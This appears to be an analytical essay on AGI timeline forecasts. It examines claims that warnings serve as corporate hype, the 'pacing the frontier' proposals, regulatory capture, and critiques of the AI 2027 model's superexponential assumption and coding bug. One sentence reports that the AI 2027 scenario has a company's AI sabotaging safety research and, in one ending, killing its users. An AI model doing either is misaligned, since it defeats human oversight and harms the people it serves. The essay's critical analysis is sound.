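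Plan A is another year-by-year story, but in this one the American government makes only good decisions. Everyone else behaves as the team thinks they really would. Without intervention, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the two governments delay it until 2040:

1. The United States proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts because it is also worried about AI and would rather have an enforced tie than lose the race.
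2. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips and track down the existing ones. The team thinks they could find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to data centres that each other's inspectors can audit.
4. Companies go on training models there, below a limit on capability that both countries raise together.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and put those AIs to work on making superintelligence safe.

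The plan's authors expect the agreement to break down eventually, as other arms control treaties have, so they don't call for a longer delay. They also worry about the missing 1.5% of chips. They calculate that a country using its hidden chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, so the agreement provides only a limited delay. Better algorithms could shorten that time by letting people train dangerous models on a few ordinary machines.

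A commenter on the forum GreaterWrong thought the plan did too little about this last problem, and wanted governments to stop researchers from sharing new methods. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. The team later told the same commenter that "Plan S", an indefinite halt also sketched in the document, was a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

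"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants the development of superintelligence to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". Alexander argues that even at this slower pace, progress would be faster than most accelerationists expect, with a cure for cancer by 2035 and economies more than doubling every year. He admits that this depends on the forecast. If AI produces only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he writes, then he is "wrong about everything" and the plan hardly matters.

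The authors don't expect governments to follow their advice. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that they give their own proposal, Plan A, a 3–15% chance of happening, and think the most likely outcome, at 25–50%, is that companies and governments race ahead at full speed. If their hopes had shaped these forecasts, they would probably have given their plan better odds. But low odds also make their warning more urgent, so the odds don't show that their forecast of when superintelligence will arrive is unbiased.

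## The charge that AGI forecasts sell AI companies

*AI 2027* says it aimed for accuracy, and many of its critics believe that. Their complaint is that such forecasts benefit AI companies. A company that may be three years from AGI is worth much more than one with a useful chatbot, and it gets free publicity whenever anyone, friend or opponent, says that AGI is three years away.

### How a warning can raise a company's value

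Suppose an AI company will be worth $5 trillion if it builds AGI and $50 billion if its products turn out to be ordinary software. An investor who gives AGI a 2% chance should value the company at

0.02 × $5,000 billion + 0.98 × $50 billion = $149 billion

If the investor raises that chance to 5%, the value doubles to about $298 billion. The date matters too. To someone who wants a return of 25% a year, $5 trillion is worth about $2.6 trillion today if it comes in three years, but $176 billion if it comes in fifteen.

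The danger of AGI lowers an investor's valuation of an AI company surprisingly little. If a scientist warns that AGI is coming and has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the investor takes 10% off the value of success. But if the same warning raises his estimate of the chance of success from 2% to 5%, he now values the company at about $270 billion, far more than before.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel named this kind of warning "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, meaning criticism that accepts a company's claims about the power of its product and objects only to the consequences. Critics of social media, for example, often assumed that the platforms could control what people think. That assumption might make advertisers more willing to buy ads there.

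The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar argument about AI in *The AI Con* (2025). They see "boosters", who promise abundance, and "doomers", who fear extinction, as two sides of one sales campaign, because both tell the public that AI is about to become extremely powerful. They say people meanwhile pay less attention to present harms, such as automated decisions that wrongly deny someone benefits.

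The book's low opinion of the technology has dated quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that models now write most of the code at major AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely write a line. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on AI being useless. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay as partly "a positioning statement" and counted twelve uses of his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which describes something frightening that a business might also want to rent.

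Warnings can also hurt AI companies by bringing regulation, putting off customers and making good engineers reluctant to apply. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks a company would have to be "incredibly dumb" to invent them as a marketing plan. That is a reasonable answer to people who allege a plot, but a weaker one to Vinsel, whose mechanism works even if nobody planned it.

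### Promises without a deadline

The claims behind ordinary hype are usually tested before long. If a new kind of insulin fails, for example, its makers find it hard to recover. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that claims about AGI avoid such tests because so much about it is undefined, including when it will arrive, what it will do and how it will make money. He calls the result "deep hype", a long-running promise to transform civilisation that nobody can check now.

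Uncertainty about dates is particularly useful to AI companies in his account. Investors have to hurry because AGI may be near, but a company that hasn't built it yet hasn't failed, because it may also be far away. In September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is in 2030 and five thousand is in 2038, so the phrase suggests urgency without committing him to much.

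OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial definition of AGI, which would count as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits.

The theory fits Altman's remark well, but it fits badly with forecasts that give specific dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. *AI 2027*, whatever its faults, gives its events month by month, so vagueness does not protect it.

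Belsunces Gonçalves also says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles. Showing this would require comparing the dates of forecasts with those of funding rounds, but he mostly just asserts it. He is careless with chronology elsewhere, placing a March 2023 open letter six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May.

A second scholarly version of the charge concerns leaders who criticise hype while producing it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei begins by explaining that he has said little about AI's benefits because companies that promote them can sound like propagandists, and because he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets. He then predicts the end of most diseases, a doubling of the human lifespan and the lasting triumph of liberal democracy.

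Barkett calls this the "self-exemption move": criticising prophets makes the author seem more reasonable, so readers are more willing to accept a prophecy from him. Altman does it in one sentence, conceding that the story won't be "entirely positive" before returning to the benefits.

Careful writers also admit doubts before making a large claim, so Barkett asks whether the admission changes anything that follows, by narrowing the claims or introducing real alternatives. He finds that Amodei's does not. This seems a little harsh, since Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of experiments in the physical world, and Barkett grants that the list is real analysis. Barkett's better complaint is about Amodei's numbers, which don't come from a model. Amodei guesses that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, then says he is open to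 a speed-up of 100 to 200 times (1,000 years of progress in five to ten).

Barkett says that none of this is evidence of bad faith. He thinks the job requires such an essay, since two rivals with very different styles both wrote one. But both writers run AI companies, and he has no essays by people who expect the same future but have nothing to sell, so he can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the belief.

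### *AI 2027* as a funding pitch

In August 2025 the blogger SE Gyges published a long critique that called *AI 2027* an investor pitch for OpenAI. Gyges noted that OpenAI had lost about $5 billion in 2024, expected to lose $8 billion in 2025 and was raising $40 billion. At $8 billion a year, that money would last five years, so Gyges argued that the company needed something far more profitable than chatbot subscriptions by about 2030. *AI 2027* describes that kind of success for its fictional company, OpenBrain, which by October 2027 is worth $8 trillion and earns $191 billion a year in revenue.

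Gyges found more evidence in the details:

- OpenBrain starts 3–9 months ahead of its competitors, which is what someone would have to believe to prefer its shares to theirs, and which outsiders can hardly check.
- The story says that AI agents in 2025 "function more like employees", although the real ones needed far more supervision than any employee.
- The main rival is Chinese, a theme that helps companies win money and light regulation in Washington.

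Gyges argued that Kokotajlo had spent years in a company where only favourable facts circulated. Whenever the honest answer to a question in the forecast was "maybe", Gyges wrote, the authors chose the answer OpenAI would have liked. Gyges did not accuse them of taking money, and thought it implausible that Kokotajlo would deliberately promote OpenAI.

The AI researcher Neel Nanda called this dismissal ridiculous. He pointed out that most of the authors had never worked at an AI company. He also knew from talking to Kokotajlo that he had held similar views before joining OpenAI, and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario supports that account. Gyges replied that the general idea of self-improving AI was old, but that the particular route in *AI 2027* looked like OpenAI's business plan.

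A simpler explanation for the pattern of convenient answers is that anyone writing a story in which superintelligence arrives by 2028 has to assume that the benchmarks measure something real, that the trends continue and that AI speeds up research. The answers are also not independent, because someone who already expects rapid progress for other reasons will tend to say yes to all of them. If there are ten such questions, ten favourable answers are therefore more likely than they would be if each were an independent coin flip, which would produce that result about once in a thousand times.

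The story also contains much that no company would put in a pitch. Spies steal OpenBrain's most valuable asset, the company's best model sabotages safety research, and in one ending its AI kills its users. An investor could still rely on the revenue projections and ignore the rest.

Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI could have used the same forecast in just the same way if someone who had never heard of the company had written it. So *AI 2027* could help OpenAI raise money even if OpenAI never influenced its authors. Kokotajlo himself worries that the forecast might help the company in this way.

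### Aschenbrenner's essays and his fund

Aschenbrenner is a more obvious target, because he was founding an investment firm when he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. His forecast extends two trends. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as useful. Together these multiply a model's effective computing power by roughly ten each year, or

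10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000

in four years. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school student. Another jump of that size would produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027, and he expected an intelligence explosion to follow.

He also predicted that the US government would start a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could be trusted with superintelligence. He clearly wanted the government to start one. He called for much tighter security at AI companies to keep their secrets from China, and said the United States had to build the necessary data centres at home. A reader who accepted all of this would expect heavy investment in chips and power stations.

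His fund, also called Situational Awareness, bought shares in that kind of company and stakes in a few startups, including Anthropic. Its early backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, when the S&P 500 gained about 6%. In a regulatory filing, the fund reported American share and option positions of about $5.5 billion at the end of 2025, although such filings can make a fund that uses options look larger than it is.

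These results support one of his predictions, that companies would spend enormous sums on AI, but they are much weaker evidence about AGI. The fund makes money if other investors become convinced that AGI is near, whether or not they are right. Someone who bought the same shares expecting only that AI would be popular would have done just as well.

His financial interest is nonetheless hard to separate from his belief. Someone who sincerely believed in 2024 that AGI was three years away would very likely have bought shares in chip and power companies. The essays can't have moved markets that large by much, so their main commercial value was probably in attracting clients, whom he would have wanted whether or not he believed his forecast.

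### The companies that asked to slow down

In 2026 the suspicion spread from forecasts to requests for regulation. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* in July included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, later put the total at more than 1,300. Signing did not commit anyone to slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting on the statement, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

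Early in September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry altogether. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* recounts. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His three steps ask for increasing amounts of cooperation:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
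2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei expected people to accuse him of hype or of trying to capture his regulators, since they had done so before. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the proposal easier for his rivals to accept but makes their acceptance less informative.

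Altman and Musk supported him the same day, as Murphy reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). So did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. One signatory had already said in July that Hassabis supported being able to slow down. David Sacks answered "go ahead", and no law stops a company from slowing its own work. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train AI, opposed the idea. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

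The most detailed attack came from Dave Karpf, who studies political communication. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to business. He writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was leading the race, had just reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.

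Karpf also thinks the evaluators would be too weak. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have the backing of a government that can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits among its staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while earning large fees from Enron. This is his strongest point, because it would hold even if everyone involved were honest. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he concludes that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

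### Whether it is regulatory capture

The conservative commentator Erick Erickson makes a related accusation in *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News. His example of regulatory capture is the American airlines, which gained control of the Civil Aeronautics Board. In 40 years, the board never approved a new major airline. The Patriot Post's reprint, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), highlights his charge that AI companies want antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel".

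The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that regulatory capture doesn't fit this case, and his co-blogger Cowen (2026) agrees in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* that the standard model fails here. The airlines took over an existing agency, whereas American AI companies have no comparable agency to take over and are asking for rules that don't exist yet. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks this makes matters worse, because companies that originate the rules don't need to capture anyone.

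Bietti and Bellon say the classic accounts of capture are too narrow for technology companies (*Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Officials depend on these companies for information and digital infrastructure, so the companies influence the law before any agency starts work. Forecasts are part of that information. If only a few companies know how fast AI research is speeding up, a government that wants to regulate it has to start from what those companies say.

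Whether regulation protects a leading AI company depends on the kind of rule. Suppose that audits cost every developer $100 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would pay 0.2% of it, while a startup with revenue of $500 million would pay 20%, so the large company might welcome the expense. If a rule instead let every company improve its models by only a fixed amount each quarter, a company that is six months ahead would stay six months ahead. A limit on how capable a model can be would let the others catch up while the leader waits. Which of these limits Anthropic supports is therefore evidence of whether it is trying to protect its lead.

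Amodei (2026) gave more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law that would make companies assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development completely, and would pace the frontier as a whole. He wanted states to remain mostly free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they had complied with the new law. A company seeking lenient rules for itself would probably have left those parts out, although proposing them puts little burden on a company until a legislature acts.

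Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it, but says that at other times it doesn't.

Cowen explains the companies' behaviour differently. He thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe the other two can't be trusted with very powerful AI. In his view, they already have plenty of money, so each sincerely wants his own company to win for the good of the world, which also suits his selfish interests. Cowen tells readers to believe these men when they claim to be acting for others. Karpf also believes Amodei, but finds his sincerity much less comforting, because a man who is certain that the world needs his company to win can excuse almost anything that helps it.

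### What accelerationists sell

People who want faster AI development have at least as much money at stake. Nvidia earned almost 90% of its revenue from data centres in the financial year that ended in January 2025, so Huang would lose a great deal if AI companies slowed down. Andreessen's firm owns shares in many AI startups, including OpenAI. Verdon's company, Extropic, designs AI chips. In 2025 the New York Times counted more than 400 AI-related investments among the holdings of David Sacks, who was then advising President Trump on AI. Sacks denied that he had a conflict of interest.

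Belsunces Gonçalves places Andreessen's manifesto in the tradition of venture capital, where investors encourage founders to promise more than they can yet deliver. The manifesto's claim that slowing AI causes deaths is convenient for someone who owns AI companies, just as warnings about AI's power can be convenient for Amodei. An accelerationist who dismisses safety warnings as marketing should be equally suspicious of reassurances from a chip seller.

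Both sides also fund political groups. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. OpenAI's leaders appear on both sides, since Altman endorsed pacing while Brockman was funding opposition to regulation.

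Sceptics can have a financial stake too. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he isn't worried about AI and runs a $3 billion AI company. LeCun has long argued that today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and his company is working on an alternative, so he would gain if investors came to agree with him.

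The views of people without large stakes are therefore useful evidence. Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the same danger. This is good evidence that companies didn't invent the fear of AI. But it concerns how dangerous AI could be, not how soon AGI will arrive, and a researcher can give a 10% chance of extinction while expecting AGI to take another forty years.

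Alexander also shows that Amodei's worries are older than his company, Anthropic, which makes it very unlikely that Amodei adopted them to help it sell shares in 2026. In 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion of how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he spoke on a podcast about getting rival AI developers to cooperate. His ethics adviser then proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race, but recalls that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money.

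### What an interest proves

Bayes's rule gives a way to measure how much a statement reveals about the person who makes it:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × P(statement | sincere) ÷ P(statement | salesman)

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a sincere person would make the statement divided by the chance that a salesman would. If the ratio is 1, the statement is not evidence about which of them is speaking.

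The percentages below are invented to show how the rule works for someone who starts out thinking that sincerity and salesmanship are equally likely.

| What the person does | If sincere | If a salesman | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says AGI is near and dangerous | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Asks for a rule that binds all rivals equally | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
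| Risks $2 million to stay free to criticise an employer | 20% | 1% | 20 | 95% |
| Declines to take that risk | 80% | 99% | 0.81 | 45% |

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, though Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Hardly any salesman would do that, so his refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said. But most sincere people wouldn't refuse either, because they have mortgages and families. Someone who keeps his shares has therefore given only slight evidence of bad faith, which is why the last row changes so little.

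Karpf's argument about the share sale depends on the same comparison. A salesman would almost never delay going public, perhaps one time in a hundred. If nine out of ten sincere executives would also go ahead, perhaps because they need money to stay at the frontier, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.9, and the sale is very weak evidence against sincerity. If only half of them would go ahead, the ratio is about 0.5, and Karpf has a reasonable case. He and Amodei's defenders agree that the company kept preparing its sale, but they disagree about what a worried person would have done.

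A sacrifice is also good evidence of sincerity only if someone merely trying to sell a product would be unwilling to make it. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model looks expensive, but a company about to sell shares might accept the delay to gain a reputation for care. Altman and Musk gave up nothing when they agreed with Amodei in September, since nobody had to slow down unless everyone did. Coxon's resignation was stronger evidence, because he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares and could no longer profit from the products he was warning about.

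Knowing a forecaster's motives doesn't settle whether AGI is near. That question requires a different ratio, the chance of hearing the forecast if AGI is near divided by the chance of hearing it if AGI isn't. A pure salesman makes the same forecast in both cases, so the ratio is 1, and a listener who thought there was a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 should stay at 30% rather than drop to 10%. If a sincere insider would make the forecast 60% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the ratio is 3, and the listener should move from 30% to about 56%. If the insider turned out to be a pure salesman, the listener should return to 30%.

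Sincerity doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Suppose a hundred researchers honestly state when they expect AGI, and ten of them expect it within five years. Investors looking for enormous returns fund those ten, so every AI company soon has a founder who believes that AGI is close. Journalists who interview the founders then hear the same forecast ten times, even though the other ninety researchers may still be right.

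## Whether the model carried the story in AI 2027

When a forecaster says that AGI may arrive in 2027 because a model gave that date, readers can check the model. If the forecaster chose the date first and built the model afterwards, the model gives the date little support, and critics have more reason to call the forecast advocacy. *AI 2027* is the best-documented case because its authors published their code, argued with critics in public and later listed their own mistakes.

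### How the original model worked

The timeline model estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as the point when the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. Each agent must also finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

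The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizons:

1. Start at 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, completed 80% of the time. (This is a stricter standard than the usual 50%.)
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need.
3. Work out how long the horizon will take to grow that far, if it now doubles every 4.5 months.
4. Add about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models in-house than they have released.
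5. Shorten the wait to allow for AI's growing help with AI research.

A computer repeats this thousands of times, drawing most of the numbers at random from ranges the forecasters chose. Some of those ranges are very wide. Lifland's range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years of human work, with a best guess of ten years. He thought six months would be enough on real tasks, but raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Jurkovic's best guess was a month and a half.

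The second method, which Lifland trusted more, starts when AI reaches about the level of the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out. Lifland added 18 months for longer tasks, three for large codebases, six for working without automatic feedback and about seven for cost and speed, plus smaller amounts for other gaps. These are months of progress at the 2024 rate, so AI's help with research would also shorten the calendar time they take.

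Lifland's median was August 2027 with the first method and December 2028 with the second. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who used the second method with their own numbers, got 2032.

### A horizon that becomes infinite

If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, its growth is exponential and appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls such a line "a great place for a forecast to start". But Lifland gave regular doubling only a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to a faster, "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to a slower one. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

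On the faster curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. In general, if the first doubling takes T, the horizon becomes infinite after 10T, whatever the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

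The simulation stops when the horizon reaches its target, so it never uses the infinite value. But the dates still get closer together as the limit approaches. After n doublings, 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months have passed. Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's target takes about 10 doublings, and going to Lifland's takes about 16. The table shows how long each would take, without adjusting for cost or for AI's help with research. Its last two rows use an absurdly low starting point of 15 nanoseconds.

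| Starting horizon | Growth | Time to reach 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Time to reach 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Regular doubling | 45 months | 73 months |
| 15 minutes | Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | Regular doubling | 206 months | 234 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | Each doubling 10% shorter | 45 months | 45 months |

Lifland's target is more than 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. That difference adds more than two years with regular doubling, but only eight months on the faster curve. Dividing the starting value by 60 billion also adds only eight months to Lifland's date.

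The 10% matters far more. If each doubling took 2% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after almost 19 years. At 5% it would take 7.5 years, and at 20% only 22.5 months. Yet the original model used exactly 10% in every run that followed the faster curve. Lifland told Filan, the host of AXRP, that he had set the figure crudely, because it seemed "roughly reasonable".

### titotal's objections

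In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique almost as long as the document it examined. Much of the critique concerned the faster curve, for which Lifland and Jurkovic had given four reasons.

The first was that the time horizons METR measures had been doubling faster since 2024. titotal replied that this rested on only a few data points, and that a recent speed-up could be a one-off gain or the start of a faster but regular trend, neither of which would make every later doubling shorter than the last.

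The second was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems to require less new skill than going from one day to two. A month has about 20 working days, which is about 4.3 doublings from one day, so under the 10% rule the later step takes about 64% as long as the earlier one (0.9^4.3 ≈ 0.64). titotal doubted this even for people. An amateur can get through a week's programming by following tutorials, but a year-long project takes experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

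The third argument was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this change supports the opposite conclusion. If two models come out a year apart, the first seven months after it was finished and the second one month after, then the company finished them 18 months apart, and progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to drop the argument, and the document now calls it mistaken.

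The last argument was that an AI better than any human at tasks of every length should have an infinite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves weren't sure that this followed from METR's definition, which measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats a person. titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, since it would mean doing tasks that take a human forever. Even if the argument is right, it establishes only that the curve must bend upward at some point, not when it will or that 10% is the right figure.

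titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. In Jurkovic's version, AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. But Jurkovic had separately estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The typical faster curve, with AI's help included, also fitted METR's earlier measurements badly.

A better fit would have done little to narrow the forecast, because METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and both matched the data about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in that year. Across six curves, each with a plausible justification, the superhuman coder could arrive within a year, in ten years or never. This is titotal's strongest objection, because even with the code fixed, the forecasters would have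 had to choose a curve without enough data to justify the choice. The same lack of data also weakens the case for being confident that AGI is far away, and most of titotal's six curves did reach a superhuman coder within about ten years.

The model's insensitivity to its starting point drew the most attention. When a Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely date stayed in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. Lifland and Jurkovic reply that the chance of the faster curve depends on where the horizon starts, so anyone who lowers the start should lower that chance too. This is a fair reply to the 15-nanosecond test, since nobody believes in that starting point, but it does less to explain why two forecasters could disagree 80-fold about the target and hardly disagree about the date.

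titotal also found that the RE-Bench part of the second method did little work. The document fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and predicts that AI will match the best human in 2026. The simulation ignores this curve and uses dates that each forecaster typed in. The fit also assumes that scores will level off at around 2.0, well above the 1.5 assigned to the best human. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the curve showed that AI had almost stopped improving, which titotal didn't believe either. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word after finding the typed-in dates in one of its tables.

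### The graph and the presentation

A side note in *AI 2027* explained the early-2027 date with a graph of the horizon curving steeply upward. The graph plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, left out the two oldest models and gave the reduction per doubling as 15% instead of 10%. More seriously, the curve didn't come from the forecasting model. Lifland told titotal that it was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. Alexander and Kokotajlo had posted versions of it with newer AI systems added, as weak evidence that the forecast was on track. After titotal complained, Lifland plotted simulations that did produce a superhuman coder in March 2027. He agreed that the published curve didn't represent them, and apologised.

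titotal had no objection to rough models or to science fiction, but did object to people treating a rough model as rigorous research and making life decisions because of it. The site's front page was fairly careful, and called the scenario a best guess. But Kokotajlo had announced it as "deeply researched", and others, including Alexander, sometimes pointed to the length of the supporting papers as a reason to take it seriously. The team later estimated that the timeline model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. It had sent the timeline paper to the people who reviewed the later drafts of the story, but thought that almost none of them had looked at it.

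Lifland accepted that readers could have got the wrong impression. He had thought it obvious that any AGI forecast depends on guesses. He also said he was hesitant to add a prominent warning, because readers outside his circle might then completely dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning.

That hesitation is the best evidence in the episode for the charge of advocacy. Someone who holds back a caveat because of how readers will react is managing what they believe, even if he thinks he is steering them toward the truth. But Lifland volunteered that he had hesitated in a public discussion, and in December 2025 the team added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

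### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and said their forecast was, unfortunately, the best available. They first wrote that titotal's critique wouldn't change their median much, then edited the reply to say it might.

They already knew of a larger problem. An earlier critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted a revision in May that pushed Lifland's two medians back by 18 and 15 months. Most of the change came from accounting for diminishing returns. The original model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, progress would stay twice as fast. But researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries sooner. As an extreme example, Lifland told Filan that an AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold would achieve almost nothing once algorithms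 were close to their theoretical limit.

The program also contained a bug. The program was supposed to raise the speed of research gradually from 1.1 to 8.5 times normal, but halfway there it used 3.06 instead of 1.87. According to the document, the bug shifted the median by about nine months.

These errors mattered because AI's help with research made the forecast date much earlier. With regular doubling and Lifland's best guesses, that help moved the first method's date from mid-2031 to September 2028. The supposedly regular curve was therefore faster than exponential too.

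All the errors described here made the date too early. Critics would expect that from people who wanted an early date, but it doesn't prove that the team wanted one. Programmers look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them, and 2027 didn't surprise this team, so they may have checked less carefully.

### Where the date came from

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defended the authors by playing down the model. He doubted that it had shaped the beliefs of almost anyone involved. He compared it to a rough calculation that a writer does in the middle of a blog post to check that an idea isn't crazy.

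Kokotajlo thought this was partly right but understated the influence of the modelling. His original median of 2027 came from arguments about training AI on longer tasks and from a crude early version of the second method. The published model came later and was part of the reason he moved his median to 2028. He said the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. Other parts of the research influenced the story more. For example, the team used its estimates of computing power directly and took the AI's goals from a list of possibilities it had drawn up. Lifland told Filan that the timeline and takeoff forecasts were "mainly" an explanation of the team's reasoning.

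The evidence for 2027 was the judgement of a few people who had thought about AI for years, one of whom had a good record. Readers who took the model as the evidence were mistaken. The model showed that this judgement could be written down without obvious contradiction, which has some value but isn't an independent reason to believe it.

Passing the check is stronger evidence for 2027 if the model could easily have failed it. A model with this many adjustable numbers is unlikely to fail, so passing is weak evidence. For example, suppose the model had a 90% chance of making 2027 look plausible if the date was right, and an 80% chance if it was wrong. Someone who had given 2027 a 20% chance should then raise that to about 22%.

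This defence also limits titotal's critique, because if AI 2027 didn't get its date from the model, refuting the model doesn't refute the date. It does remove a reason many readers thought they had for believing the date, so they have to ask again how far they trust Kokotajlo and Lifland.

### Whether a flawed model is better than none

In *Exploring AI 2027 Forecasting and Mathematical Contributions*, venkii summarises an essay on the question "How much value is the math really contributing?" The essay's examples of things to forecast include when someone's hair will go grey and whether Taiwan will govern itself in 2050. A formula for grey hair could draw on records of thousands of families, and a person might learn something new from it, but a formula for Taiwan would mostly turn its author's opinions into numbers.

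*AI 2027* falls in between. METR measured the starting horizon and the past rate of doubling. The forecasters guessed the target, the 10% and the eventual speed of AI-assisted research, and these guesses influenced the date more than the measurements did.

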